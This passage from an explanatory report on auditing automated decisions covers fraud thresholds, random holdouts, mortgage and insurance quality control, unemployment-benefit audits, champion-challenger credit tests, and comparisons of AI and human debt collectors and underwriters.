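Suppose the limit is 2%, the risk is 5% and the possible rise is 0.05 percentage points a day. If the audited payments are 10 days old on average, the allowance for change is 0.5 points and the manager needs 199 clean audits instead of 149. At 20 days, she needs 299. At 40 days, the allowance equals the limit, and no number of audits is enough. Trying many thresholds also raises the number of audits needed, because each one is another chance to be misled. With 40 candidate thresholds for each of the two automatic actions and no allowance for change, she needs at least 390 clean audits in the first period under Deng's formulas.

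### Too little auditing also creates work

Deng tested the method on public records of past transactions, simulating the audits and the delay before their results arrived. The largest dataset, IEEE-CIS, has about 334,000 online payments in a 112-day test period. The table shows how the analysts' total workload changed with the audit rate when results took three days. Unlike the review rate used so far, the total includes audits. Deng reports the totals, and the two middle columns are calculated from them.

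| Share of automated payments audited | Payments left to analysts | Audits of automated payments | Total reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23.2% | 3.8% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 14.7% | 8.5% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 11.9% | 17.6% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 10.9% | 26.7% | 37.6% |

Raising the audit rate from 5% to 10% adds 4.7 percentage points of auditing but provides enough evidence to cut ordinary review by 8.5 points. Above 10%, extra audits add more work than they save. The best rate depends on the data. With no delay, it was 20% for the other two datasets, ULB (European card payments) and Elliptic++ (Bitcoin transactions).

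Delay weakens the evidence because fewer results have arrived and those that have are older. On the card data, with 10% of payments audited, the evidence was strong enough to automate an action 25.4% of the time with no delay, 12.1% with a delay of three hours and 2.9% with a delay of seven hours. On the Bitcoin data, a delay of seven periods reduced automation from 75.3% to 42.4%. A firm that waits for card disputes faces delays of weeks, so unless it accepts an auditor's opinion as the answer, these figures overstate how often it could automate an action.

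The assumption about change matters even more. On IEEE-CIS, the software could decide 84.4% of payments if the manager assumed that fraud wasn't rising. Allowing for a rise of 0.02 points a day reduced this to 53.0%, and 0.05 points a day reduced it to 5.4%. Deng tried to estimate a suitable allowance from earlier audits, but they were too sparse. In a simulation where the true error rate was just above the limit, a manager who allowed for only half the real rise wrongly authorised automation up to 61% of the time.

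One stress test, on synthetic bank account applications, failed a criterion that Deng had set beforehand. With an allowance for change equal to 10% of the error limit per month, the method was supposed to return every application to human review, but in all ten runs it left nearly all of them automated, 99.2% on average. Deng concludes that no single rate of change can serve as a universal signal to stop, because the age of the evidence also matters. A simpler explanation is that only 1.3% of the test applications were fraudulent, so the software could have approved every one of them and stayed within its 2% limit.

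On the card data, Deng's method also left people with more of the work (46.0%) than thresholds set from early audits did (29.1%), and both kept fraud among approved payments far below the limit. The experiments used recorded outcomes instead of analysts' judgments, so they also don't account for auditors' mistakes. The pattern in the table is the most useful result for a manager, though the best audit rate will differ from firm to firm.

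### A threshold that responds to spot checks

A weaker guarantee is possible without any assumption about change. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which people check every decision where the system's confidence is below a threshold, plus a random share of the rest. The aim is to keep the share of all errors that go unchecked close to a target.

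Suppose the target is for 10% of errors to escape, and the spot-check rate is 5%. Each error found below the threshold lowers the threshold by a tenth of a step, and each error found by a spot check raises it by 17 steps, so one spot-check error cancels out 170 of the others. This ratio matches the target because an error found at a 5% rate stands for about 20 errors, of which 19 escaped. Adding the 170 found below the threshold gives 190 errors, and the 19 that escaped are 10% of them.

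This doesn't contradict Deng's proof, because the guarantee covers the long-run average. The software can be badly wrong one week if heavier checking makes up for it later. The guarantee also becomes useful only after many errors. With steps of 0.01 on a confidence scale from 0 to 1, it takes 1,200 errors to guarantee that the escaped share is within 10 percentage points of the target. Gibbs and colleagues recognise that the method may offer little assurance when errors are rare. They also assume that auditors are always right.

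### Letting suspected fraud through

Auditors who examine a refused payment often can't tell whether the customer was honest. The surest way to find out is to let the payment go ahead. Stripe did this with a random sample, as Manapat, then a manager there, described in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk recorded in 2018. This is a holdout (a group of cases exempt from a firm's normal rule) rather than an audit, because no person examines the payments.

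In his made-up example, Stripe processes a million payments and would block the 100,000 that score above 50. It lets through 5% of those at random, and 4,000 of the 5,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Each released payment represents 20 that scored above 50, so that group contains about 80,000 frauds. Another 10,000 frauds scored below 50 and went through. The model therefore catches about 80,000 of the 90,000 frauds, or 89%, and about 80% of the payments it blocks are fraudulent.

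Releasing the same share of payments at every score wastes money on obvious fraud. Manapat recommended releasing more payments just above the threshold, where the model is least certain, and perhaps one in 1,000 or 10,000 at the top of the scale. Analysts then weight each released payment by one divided by its chance of release. This weighting made Stripe's estimates unstable, because one payment with a weight of 10,000 could shift a 90-day average. Thieves retry declined cards, so Manapat advised releasing or blocking all the attempts in one checkout session together.

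The released payments are also useful for training. Manapat described how a model retrained after a year of blocking does much worse than the original, because the frauds most useful for training are no longer in the data. A firm can use the same sample to test any number of new models or cutoffs. In Stripe's *How we built it*, an engineer puts the share of legitimate payments that Radar wrongly blocks at 0.1%. It's hard to see how a firm could estimate that figure well without releasing some payments.

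Lenders can do the same with loans. According to *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019), the German lender Kreditech granted small loans to 1,967 customers without scoring them. Their default rate was 1.7 times that of normally accepted borrowers. Kreditech accepted about 69% of its other applicants. If the unscored group was typical of all applicants, those Kreditech normally rejected would have defaulted about 3.2 times as often as those it accepted.

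### Required samples in mortgage lending

Fannie Mae, a government-backed company that buys mortgages from US lenders, makes them audit their own loans after closing. Under *D1-3-01, Lender Post-Closing Quality Control Review Process* (2026), a lender must check either a random 10% of each month's loans or a statistical sample with 95% confidence and 2% precision. Reviewers must go through the full file, and the lender has 90 days to finish the cycle. The lender samples the loans it originates separately from those it acquires.

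Lenders must also pick out loans that look risky, such as those whose borrowers miss early payments, but these can't replace the random sample. A targeted sample finds more defects per file but can't show how common defects are overall. If the random sample counted towards the search for bad loans, a lender under pressure would have a reason to drop it.

For a defect rate around 2%, the statistical option requires about 190 loans every six months, however many loans the lender makes. Fannie Mae's *Beyond the Guide* (2023) recommends this option for lenders that make more than 3,500 loans a year, which is roughly where the 10% sample becomes larger than the statistical one. In addition to the lenders' own audits, Fannie Mae reviews a random sample of newly delivered loans itself (Fannie Mae, 2019).

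### Holdouts in life insurance

A life insurer that skips medical exams may wait decades to learn whether its decisions were right. Most US programmes started in 2017 or later and attract young, healthy customers, so few of those customers have died. Rather than wait, insurers use random holdouts, in which randomly chosen applicants who qualified to skip the full exam have to take it anyway, and post-issue audits, in which an underwriter checks medical records after the decision.

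Seeman and Herzog (2024), in *Accelerated Underwriting*, pooled the results for more than 33,000 randomly audited people in 30 programmes. The audits put 81% of them in the same risk class as the accelerated process had. The insurers' mistakes would raise the expected cost of death claims by an estimated 12% based on the holdouts and 15% based on the post-issue audits. Of the tobacco users in the sample, 40% had not disclosed their tobacco use.

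The two kinds of audit find different errors, so an insurer that used only one would get a misleading picture. In Munich Re's follow-up, *Misclassification reasons driving mortality slippage in accelerated underwriting*, the quick decision matched the holdout result in 77% of cases and the post-issue audit result in 86%, although the holdouts implied the lower extra cost. Lab tests reveal hidden smokers and many small differences in weight or cholesterol. They also find nine times as many applicants whom the quick process had treated too harshly. Doctors' records more often reveal a serious illness or drug use that the applicant didn't mention.

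Holdouts also have a selective labels problem, because about 10% of applicants withdraw when the insurer asks them to take the exam. Suppose 5% of those who stay have a serious undisclosed illness. The true rate among everyone selected could be from 4.5%, if none of those who withdrew have one, to 14.5%, if all of them do, and people with something to hide are more likely to withdraw.

The reinsurer SCOR gives 5% to 10% as the typical holdout rate. Munich Re's *Random holdouts* reports a rate of about 5% in Canada in 2025 for eligible applications of $500,000 or more. It recommends aiming for several hundred to 1,000 cases a year instead of a fixed percentage. Insurers often start a programme with a high rate, sometimes 100%, and reduce it as they gain confidence. Never raising it again is risky, because Seeman and Herzog found that the estimated extra cost was rising over time in more programmes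 than it was falling.

### Auditing unemployment benefits

The US unemployment insurance system audits denials as well as payments, whether software or staff decided the claim. Each state draws random samples every week. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26* (2025) sets the yearly sample at 360 paid claims in the ten smallest states and 480 in the others. Every state also audits 150 denials a year of each of three types: the worker had earned too little, had left the last job for a disqualifying reason, or had failed some other condition. Investigators reconstruct each sampled claim from verified information (U.S. Department of Labor, *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description*).

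This works for refusals because eligibility depends mostly on facts that an investigator can check without paying a doubtful claim, such as past wages. *Workers Denied* (2025), from the workers' rights group NELP, describes how the department uses the results to look for system-wide problems that individual appeals can easily miss.

According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *UI Payment Integrity*, the samples cover about 24,000 payments a year nationally, or one for every $1.5 million paid out. In the year to June 2025, they showed that 12.65% of the money was overpaid and 0.50% underpaid. The figures for a single state are much less precise. The department's sample report for a state it calls "ZZ" gives an overpayment rate of 11.6%, plus or minus 3.5 points, from 383 audits. For one type of denial, 128 audits give an error rate of 11.55%, plus or minus 5.95 points. Samples of this size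 might not be large enough to show that a state had cut its errors by a fifth.

The same audits show why Deng's allowance for change is hard to set. In the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Benefit Payment Integrity*, the overpayment rate never rose by more than 2.3 percentage points in a single year between 2004 and 2020. In 2021, during the pandemic, it rose by 10.6 points, from 8.72% to 19.33%. An official who had based the allowance on the previous 16 years would have set it far too low.

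### Who bears the cost

Random audits can pay for themselves quickly, even though most find nothing and are therefore easy to cut from a budget. Suppose the shop spends $600 on auditing 150 orders that score 0.02 and discovers that 10% of such orders are fraudulent. Sending these orders to reviewers would then save $10.20 per order, so the shop would recover the cost of the audit after 59 orders.

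Deliberately releasing suspected fraud is more expensive. If the shop let through 5% of its 200 monthly refusals, about eight of the ten released orders would be fraudulent. It would lose roughly $1,500 and learn very little from such a small sample. Releases make more sense for a payment company that can pool data from thousands of merchants, and Manapat suggested setting a fixed monthly budget for releases, such as $10,000. A small shop would do better to phone some of the customers it refused.

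These programmes also burden applicants, agents and claimants. A life insurance applicant who expected an instant decision has to give blood, and the agent may lose the sale. In West Virginia, an unemployed person chosen at random for an audit can have benefits interrupted for not responding fully, according to WorkForce West Virginia's *Claim Audit*. Random selection at least spreads the burden evenly, whereas targeted checks fall repeatedly on groups the firm already suspects. But the burden is hard to justify if nobody uses the results, and Munich Re reports that some insurers run holdouts with no process for using the findings to improve their rules.

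The strongest argument for releasing some suspected fraud is that a firm that never does so can go on refusing the same kind of honest customer for years without finding out. The argument against depends on who gets hurt. A company can refund a stolen $240, but it can't undo the harm if a payment finances violence, so a bank should have investigators examine a sample of suspicious transfers instead of letting them through as an experiment. Even with ordinary card fraud, the merchant normally bears the loss when a cardholder disputes a charge, so a payment company that knowingly releases a suspicious payment to improve its own model should cover that loss.

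## Testing cutoffs on live cases in credit and collections

A lender can test whether a different cutoff works better by using it on some applicants. In a champion-challenger test, software sends a random share of cases to a new rule (the challenger) and the rest to the current one (the champion), and the lender compares the results. The test, unlike a random audit, changes what happens to people, so it can produce outcomes that the current rule never allows.

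The method developed in the management of existing credit-card accounts. Fair, Isaac and Company, the firm behind the FICO credit score, began selling "behavior scoring" in 1978, which rescored each customer every month. If an account fell behind, the lender could respond with a note on the bill, a letter, a phone call or a collection agency. The company's Adaptive Control System, sold as TRIAD, let a lender try several sets of rules for choosing among these responses at the same time. An executive of the company, now called FICO, later said the system was launched in the mid-1980s.

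Fair Isaac's *Form 10-K* (1996), an annual report to US investors, defines the champion as the rules that management considers most effective at the time. It suggests that managers try a very different challenger on a very small fraction of accounts, to avoid a large loss, and send it more accounts if it does well. That year the company launched StrategyWare, which applied the same idea to new applications.

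The card company Capital One built its strategy on testing. It ran more than 46,000 tests in 2000 and about 140,000 in five years, according to American Banker's *Capital One Fanaticism Works* (2001). The tests covered products, prices, marketing and service, so only some of them could have been about credit cutoffs.

### A lower cutoff for one applicant in twenty

A high credit score usually means low risk, whereas a high fraud score usually means high risk. Suppose a lender receives 40,000 applications a month, approves everyone who scores 680 or more and refuses the rest. Its managers want to know whether 660 would be a better cutoff, so the software picks 5% of applicants at random, 2,000 a month, and approves those who score at least 660. The software has to record each applicant's group, or people could get another chance at the lower cutoff by applying again.

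The two rules differ only for applicants who score from 660 to 679. If they make up 10% of the total, the challenger produces 200 extra loans a month.

The managers then choose an outcome to compare. The approval rate is available at once, but it would favour any lower cutoff. Defaults take longer to measure, since lenders often count a loan as bad only when a payment is 90 days late. Profit is the best measure because it includes both defaults and the income from good loans. If a repaid loan earns $150 after costs and a default loses $3,200, the lender breaks even at a default rate of 150/3,350, or about 4.5%. The single cutoff for fraud uses the same formula.

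| | 4% default | 5% default |
|---|---|---|
| Extra loans per month in the test | 200 | 200 |
| Extra defaults | 8 | 10 |
| Profit on the extra loans | $3,200 | –$3,500 |
| Monthly profit if all applicants get the new cutoff | $64,000 | –$70,000 |

Two defaults a month separate a good decision from a bad one, and chance alone typically moves the monthly count by about three. To tell a 4% default rate from 5%, with a 5% risk of error in either direction, the lender needs

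*n* = [1.645 × (√(0.04 × 0.96) + √(0.05 × 0.95)) / 0.01]²,

or about 4,640 loans. At 200 a month, that takes 23 months. If the loans run for a year, the last defaults arrive almost three years after the test began. Comparing two groups of borrowers with each other, instead of one group with a fixed break-even rate, takes about 9,300 loans in each.

Sending 20% of applicants to the challenger would cut the 23 months to about six. The cost of the test would hardly change, because 4,640 loans with a 5% default rate lose about $81,000 however quickly the lender makes them. But with a larger share, the lender would make more loans before discovering that the default rate was higher than expected. If the true rate were 15% and the lender took six months to notice, it would lose $423,000 with a 5% share and $1.7 million with a 20% share.

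If the test loans make money, 660 becomes the champion and the next challenger might be 640. The lender still sees how borrowers scoring between 660 and 679 repay, so it can reverse the change if their repayment gets worse. Raising a cutoff is harder to undo, because the lender stops seeing how people just below the new cutoff repay unless it keeps lending to a few of them at random.

### Guessing how rejected applicants would have repaid

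Before the test, this lender has no repayment records for anyone below 680, which is another instance of the selective labels problem. Many lenders fill the gap with reject inference, in which analysts infer which rejected applicants would have been good accounts and which bad. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling*, a chapter of the US bank regulator's 2007 manual for examiners, treats this as a normal step in building a model. A typical sample has at least 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants.

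One popular method, augmentation, gives more weight to the accepted borrowers who most resemble the rejected applicants. *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) points out that this method assumes the chance of default doesn't depend on whether the lender accepted the loan. If software applies a strict cutoff, there are no accepted borrowers below it to reweight. There are some if staff made exceptions, but the staff probably chose them for reasons missing from the data, such as a convincing explanation of an old debt.

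Another method, parcelling, assigns good and bad outcomes to rejected applicants one score range at a time, usually on the assumption that they are somewhat worse than accepted borrowers with similar scores. If the trend above the cutoff suggests a 4% default rate for scores between 660 and 679, an analyst who assumes that the rate for rejected applicants is 10% higher gets 4.4%, and the lower cutoff looks profitable, but assuming 20% gives 4.8%, which makes that cutoff look unprofitable. The lender can't tell from its records which assumption is right.

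*An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) calls the practical benefit of reject inference questionable, which fits the modest gains that Kozodoi and colleagues found. Rejected applicants' records on other loans are better evidence than guesses about how they would have repaid. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) follows the credit reports of accepted and rejected mortgage applicants, more than 90% of whom had at least one loan on file. But repayment of one loan may not predict repayment of another, since people may pay their mortgage before their credit card. Also, not every lender can buy such data.

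Lenders can find out whether applicants they would normally refuse will repay by lending to them, instead of guessing. BankersOnline's *OCC Credit Scoring Study*, a summary of work by another US bank regulator, describes high-volume lenders that briefly approve every applicant and give low credit limits to those they would normally refuse. The low limit caps the loss, but someone who can repay $300 may fail to repay $5,000.

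The FDIC objects that lending to applicants a bank would otherwise reject, just to improve a model, would be too expensive and potentially harmful. This is a good argument against approving everyone, but it is much weaker for applicants just below a well-chosen cutoff, whose loans should come close to breaking even. In the example, a test that might lose $81,000 could reveal a gain of $64,000 a month.

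### Near misses in South Africa

In 2004, a large South African lender ran a test like this because its senior managers thought branch staff were too strict. The lender offered working people four-month loans at an annual rate of about 200%. Karlan and Zinman (2007) designed the experiment with the lender and describe it in *Expanding Credit Access*.

Staff at eight branches divided the first-time applicants they had rejected into hopeless cases and near misses. For each of the 787 near misses, a program randomly displayed "approve" or "still reject". The chance of "approve" was 50% for applicants with better credit scores and 25% for the others. The program displayed "approve" for 325 applicants, but staff gave loans to only 172 of them. Management had told staff to follow the program, but staff pay depended partly on repayment.

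Of these borrowers, 71.5% repaid in full, compared with 76.4% of ordinary new customers. Because there were only 172 loans, the true repayment rate for near misses could plausibly be anywhere from 2 points above that of ordinary new customers to 12 points below it. The loans still made an estimated profit of about $32 each. A borrower who repaid a 1,000-rand loan on schedule paid back 1,470 rand with interest, so this lender could afford far more defaults than the lender in the earlier example. Karlan and Zinman call the exact profit figures speculative, but the managers were satisfied that the loans were worth making.

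A lender's profit doesn't show whether the loans were good for the borrowers, so Karlan and Zinman also paid for a survey six to twelve months later. Applicants whom the program had marked "approve" were 11 percentage points more likely than the other group to have a job and 5.8 points less likely to report hunger at home, though they also seemed to be under more stress. Two years after the experiment, their credit scores were no lower than the other group's.

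The lender never applied the results, because it merged into a bank holding company first. Karlan and Zinman later used the same design with a lender in Manila (*Expanding Microenterprise Credit Access*).

### AI callers and human callers

Debt collectors can run tests much faster because many late borrowers pay within days, but a quick result can mislead. In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied a large Chinese online lender that uses both people and AI to phone borrowers who have missed a payment. The AI spoke in an obviously synthetic voice and followed a script.

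Each month, the company randomly selected 10% of the larger debts owed by borrowers who were late for the second time. AI called half of these borrowers from day 2 to day 5, and people took over on day 6. People called the other half throughout. Choi and colleagues measured the money collected as a share of the overdue payment, after discounting for delay. The group that started with AI was 9 percentage points behind on day 2 and 12 points behind on day 5. Once people took over, the gap fell to 2 points by day 10 and 0.8 by day 30, but it was still 0.7 after a year.

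If the company had stopped measuring results on day 30, it might have accepted a loss of less than 1% in exchange for fewer human calls. But borrowers in the AI group were also 2.3 percentage points more likely to miss their next monthly payment, which 60% of the other group missed, and 1.3 points more likely to miss the twelfth. The gap at the twelfth payment may partly reflect further AI calls, because the company generally kept borrowers in the same group when they fell behind again.

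A poor start with a human caller did no such lasting damage. Borrowers whose first call came at a weekend paid 1.5 points less that day, but the gap was significant for only three days. Choi and colleagues suspect AI is worse at getting people to make promises they feel bound to keep. On the first call borrowers answered, AI got a promise to pay 21 points less often than human callers did, and borrowers were more likely to break the promises they made to it.

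The company also tested new versions of the AI by running them alongside the old ones on randomly assigned cases. The biggest improvement, in autumn 2021, raised the amount collected by day 5 by 3 points. The human callers then collected 3 points less on day 6, because the AI had left them the harder cases. The new version therefore added almost nothing to the total, which a test ending on day 5 would not have shown.

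The company normally used AI permanently for outstanding debts of 300 yuan (about $42) or less. Choi and colleagues compared debts just below this limit with those just above it, and found that the AI's shortfall peaked at 9 points after about a month and was still around 5 points after a year. After subtracting callers' salaries, people were better value than AI except on smaller debts, where the two were about equal.

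These cases date from 2021 and 2022, and AI has improved a great deal since, so a company that relied on the Chinese results today could easily be wrong about its own callers. Other experiments have given the opposite result. In two trials at a loan-collection firm, *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations* found that AI agents that didn't disclose they were AI outperformed human workers by 49% to 94% when they displayed an emotion that suited the situation. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between them. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions, and the AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, although professional recruiters had predicted otherwise.

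### Winners that disappoint

Testing many rules produces false winners. If a lender tries 20 challengers that are no better than the champion, and each has a 5% chance of looking better by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. Suppose one in ten of Capital One's 46,000 tests involved a real improvement, and the tests detected 80% of these. With the same 5% chance of a false winner in each of the other tests, there would be 3,680 real winners and 2,070 false ones, so more than a third of the apparent winners would be false.

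Mistakes in running the tests add to this. Capital One's *Using Experimentation for Sound Decision Making* cites an estimate by Optimizely, which sells testing software, that mistakes users regularly make lead to error rates as high as 30%. The simplest protection is to test a winning rule again on new applicants before promoting it. The second result will usually be weaker, because luck contributes to the first win.

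Random assignment ensures that both groups face the same economy during the test, but the economy may change before the lender adopts the winning cutoff. In the example, a recession that raised defaults by a quarter, from 4% to 5%, would turn the monthly gain of $64,000 into a loss of $70,000. The FDIC warns that cutoffs become less predictive as the economy and the mix of customers change. American Banker noted in 2001 that a sustained slowdown was the one thing Capital One couldn't test. The company instead assumed in every projection that a recession would start the next day, and its chief executive said its credit limits were about a quarter of the industry average.

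Tests also treat similar people differently by chance, so two applicants who both score 665 can get different answers. The South African lender experimented only on people it had already rejected, so nobody lost a loan that the normal rules would have given them, but it didn't tell applicants about the experiment. Testing a higher cutoff is harder to justify because it refuses people who would normally get credit. Either kind of test is fairest when the lender doesn't know which decision is better.

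### Whether human review is one of the options tested

Fair Isaac describes champion and challenger both as sets of rules. Regulators treated human judgment partly as a threat to scoring, and OCC (1997) warned banks that excessive overrides could undermine a model. The FDIC's manual mentions that some banks send applications with scores in a certain range to staff for further review. It also says managers should track how overrides perform, which is possible only for overrides that led to a loan.

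Even the South African experiment couldn't measure what the lender's staff contributed. They refused 153 applicants whom the program had approved, and nobody knows whether those people would have repaid. To find out, the lender would have needed a third group in which every "approve" message led to a loan.

A test that compares only automatic approval with automatic refusal can lead to the wrong decision. Suppose the lender in the example could send applicants who score from 660 to 679 to an underwriter, at $20 each. If it approved all of them automatically, 5% would default and it would lose $17.50 per applicant, so the test would favour refusal. But if the underwriter approved 60% and only 3% of those defaulted, the lender would make $9.70 per applicant after paying for the review, and by refusing them all it would miss this profit. If 4% of the underwriter's approvals defaulted, review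 would lose $10.40 per applicant and refusal would be right. The lender could find out which is true only by testing all three options, which would take thousands of loans.

Without such a test, managers can see the salaries they would save by cutting review but not the good decisions they would lose. They may also misread the reviewers' results. At the Chinese lender, human callers collected less on day 6 after the AI improved. A manager who looked only at those figures could have concluded that the callers had become worse.

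People don't always outperform the algorithm when a test does include them. *Algorithmic Decisions in Debt Collection*, in the AEA RCT Registry, describes an experiment in the Netherlands from June 2020 to January 2021 in which either an algorithm or human collection officers chose which borrowers to call. The algorithm's choices brought in more repayments with fewer calls. However, the abstract of the resulting paper by Zhou and Wang, reprinted by Boltz (2024) in *Law Review (Economics)*, reports that the algorithm drew useful signals from notes that collectors had written. A firm that also replaced the collectors could lose this information.

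## Referral rates in mortgage underwriting at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

US mortgage lending offers better evidence of what human underwriters add than the South African experiment, which couldn't show this. Researchers have compared underwriters' judgments with software's on the same US loans and tracked repayments for years. Some of the referral figures date from the first underwriting software of the 1990s.

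Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are competing government-backed companies that buy mortgages. In 1995 each released an automated underwriting system, a program that judges whether a loan meets the company's standards. Fannie Mae's is called Desktop Underwriter, and Freddie Mac's, originally Loan Prospector, is now called Loan Product Advisor.

Before automated underwriting, underwriters checked each file by hand against Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's limits. A background memo from Duke University calls these limits "knock-out rules" because a single excessive figure was enough to exclude a loan. *Automated Underwriting* (2003), a conference draft by Freddie Mac employees Gates, Waldron and Zorn, reports that the manual system broke down in the refinancing boom of 1992–93, when borrowers struggled to reach a lender by phone and loans took two months to close on average. Evidence of racial discrimination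 in Boston added to the pressure for more objective decisions.

### What a caution means

For most loans without government insurance, Loan Prospector returned either "accept" or "caution". Desktop Underwriter's equivalents are "approve" and "refer with caution". A caution is a referral, so the lender can still make the loan and sell it if it passes manual underwriting (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025, *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption*). The lender can also turn down an applicant whom the software accepted.

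A mortgage underwriter has less freedom than a fraud analyst because a referred loan has to meet the manual rules, which can be stricter than the software's. Fannie Mae's 2018 guide limited a borrower's monthly debt payments to 36% of income on manually underwritten loans, according to the Duke memo. About 58% of that year's mortgage applications were above 36%, according to Johnson and Tzur-Ilan. The software could accept many of those applicants, but an underwriter would have to find grounds for an exception. A caution can therefore end an application even if the underwriter finds no other problem.

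Lenders have good reason to turn a caution into an accept. In 2003 they paid Freddie Mac about $20 per application and could resubmit each one up to 15 times. An applicant who got a caution might offer a larger down payment, and the resubmitted application could then get an accept. A referral rate that counts only the final result leaves out the earlier cautions and the work of revising and resubmitting the application.

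An underwriter makes the final decision on each application, including those the automated system accepts, according to *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024). The review rate in mortgage lending is therefore close to 100%, and the referral rate measures only the share of files that need full manual underwriting.

### How lenders adopted the systems

Lenders were slow to adopt the software. In the first half of 1997, less than a quarter of eligible loans went through either system, according to Johnson and Tzur-Ilan. A Loan Prospector approval cost about $400 in late 1995, and lenders also had to pay for equipment and training. Neither company accepted the other's results, so a lender that wanted to compare offers had to pay for both. One lender said it loved Loan Prospector but called it "still not cost-effective".

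Another refinancing boom in 1998 changed this. Lenders would normally have had to hire many underwriters to handle the extra applications, but software was cheaper. Reported use of the two systems levelled off at just over 60% in 2001. Credit Slips' *Automated Underwriting* (2006) reports that about two-thirds of all home mortgages went through automated underwriting in 2002, including through lenders' own systems. In 2023 Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's systems handled about two-thirds of new US mortgages, so their share has probably changed little in two decades.

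Lenders also use the systems for loans they don't plan to sell. In the 1990s, some ran every application through one of the systems and underwrote by hand the ones it didn't accept. Bhutta and colleagues found that 77% of the loans that lenders kept on their own books in 2018 and 2019 had gone through an automated system.

### Fewer cautions on the same applications

Gates and colleagues ran applications that lenders had submitted in 2002 through three versions of Loan Prospector to see how updates to the model had changed its results. Because the applications were the same each time, a change in who was applying can't explain the differences between versions.

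| Version of the model | Accepted, low- and moderate-income households | Accepted, other households |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 51.7% | 70.3% |
| 2000 | 72.1% | 77.4% |
| 2002 | 83.4% | 90.3% |

The share that the software did not accept fell by about two-thirds in both groups. The accept rate rose more in the poorer group, so the gap between the two groups' rates shrank from 18.6 percentage points to 6.9.

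These rates leave out applications that the software could not score, for example because the borrower had no ordinary credit history. Such applications made up roughly 4% to 5% of the total in 2002, and presumably a person had to handle them. If they are included, Loan Prospector accepted 80% of applications from low- and moderate-income households and 86% of the others.

Gates and colleagues attribute the rise to better prediction of risk. This is plausible because a better model reduced referrals in the online shop with the thresholds unchanged. But Freddie Mac's standards were also changing. The 2002 accepts include "A-minus" loans, which Freddie Mac would buy only for an extra fee. Charging for risk allows a buyer to accept more of it, so some of the increase may have come from pricing.

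### Software against underwriters

Gates and colleagues also report a test of the software against human underwriters, which Gates, Perry and Zorn (2002) cover as well. The test used nearly 1,000 loans that a major lender had underwritten by hand in 1993 and 1994 and that Freddie Mac bought in 1995 as part of an affordable-housing programme. The researchers ran the loans through copies of the 1995 and 2000 versions of Loan Prospector and checked which borrowers had fallen 90 days behind by mid-2001.

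In the table, a delinquency of 1 is the average for the whole sample.

| Software | Underwriters | Share of loans, 1995 version | Delinquency, 1995 version | Share of loans, 2000 version | Delinquency, 2000 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Accept | 24.0% | 0.21 | 44.7% | 0.66 |
| Accept | Caution | 20.8% | 0.21 | 42.7% | 0.75 |
| Caution | Accept | 27.5% | 1.75 | 6.9% | 3.52 |
| Caution | Caution | 27.7% | 1.52 | 5.8% | 2.55 |

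When the 1995 version and the underwriters disagreed, the software was usually right. Loans that only the software accepted did as well as loans that both accepted, while loans that only the underwriters accepted were more than eight times as likely to become delinquent.

The underwriters' ratings were almost useless for predicting delinquency in this sample. When the rows are combined, the loans they rated "caution" had a slightly lower delinquency (0.96) than those they rated "accept" (1.03).

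The lender had approved every loan in the test, which weakens the evidence against the underwriters. When a loan made an underwriter cautious but still went ahead, the borrower may have had something in their favour, such as a steady job or a good explanation for an old debt. Applicants whom the lender refused are missing, which is the selective labels problem again, and the underwriters may have been right about many of them. The test shows only that the software was better at ranking loans that had already passed a human check, not that it was better at underwriting.

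Freddie Mac also had an interest in the result, since it sold the software. The groups are small; with the 2000 version, the underwriters accepted only about 70 loans that the software didn't.

In the same table, the 1995 version accepted 45% of these loans and the 2000 version accepted 87%. Delinquency among accepted loans rose from 0.21 to 0.70. Of the loans that went bad, the 1995 version had marked 91% with a caution and the 2000 version 39%.

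On balance, the extra loans that the 2000 version accepted went bad about 1.2 times as often as the average loan in the sample. A better model could have this effect without a change in the cutoff if it split a large doubtful group into loans of moderate risk and loans of very high risk. A looser cutoff would have the same effect, and the history of one limit suggests that standards did loosen.

### Higher debt limits and house prices

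That limit applies to the debt-to-income ratio, the share of a borrower's monthly income that goes to debt payments. Underwriters working by hand normally accepted ratios up to 36%. In its early years, Loan Prospector accepted ratios as high as 72%, Johnson and Tzur-Ilan report. At first, a borrower with such a high ratio generally needed a strong credit score, a large down payment or substantial savings to compensate. By 1999 both companies seem to have allowed high ratios in many more cases.

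Johnson and Tzur-Ilan separated the effect of the new rules from the effect of automation by comparing early users of the two systems. Loan Prospector applied a new statistical model from the start, while early versions of Desktop Underwriter mostly automated Fannie Mae's old manual rules. The comparison was possible because lenders tended to choose the system of the company that already bought most of their loans. The researchers compared loans to people with similar incomes in the same ZIP code and year.

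After lenders adopted Loan Prospector, the share of their loans that exceeded 2.5 times the borrower's income rose about 2 percentage points more than at the Desktop Underwriter lenders, from a base of 22%. The increase was similar across income groups. It was close to zero for loans that still had to meet other rules, such as government-insured loans, which supports the view that the software's looser limits were the cause.

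The extra borrowing pushed up house prices. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan find that by 1996, prices had risen about 1.8% more in ZIP codes where early Loan Prospector lenders' share of the mortgage market was 4.4 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher. Prices in these areas had not been growing faster before the software arrived. Extending the estimate to the whole country, they calculate that the two systems could account for a 16% rise in house prices between 1993 and 2005, but they stress that this depends on strong assumptions. An earlier study by Foote, Loewenstein and Willen concluded that underwriting technology had no material effect on prices. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan reply that the earlier study assumed lenders had adopted the software immediately.

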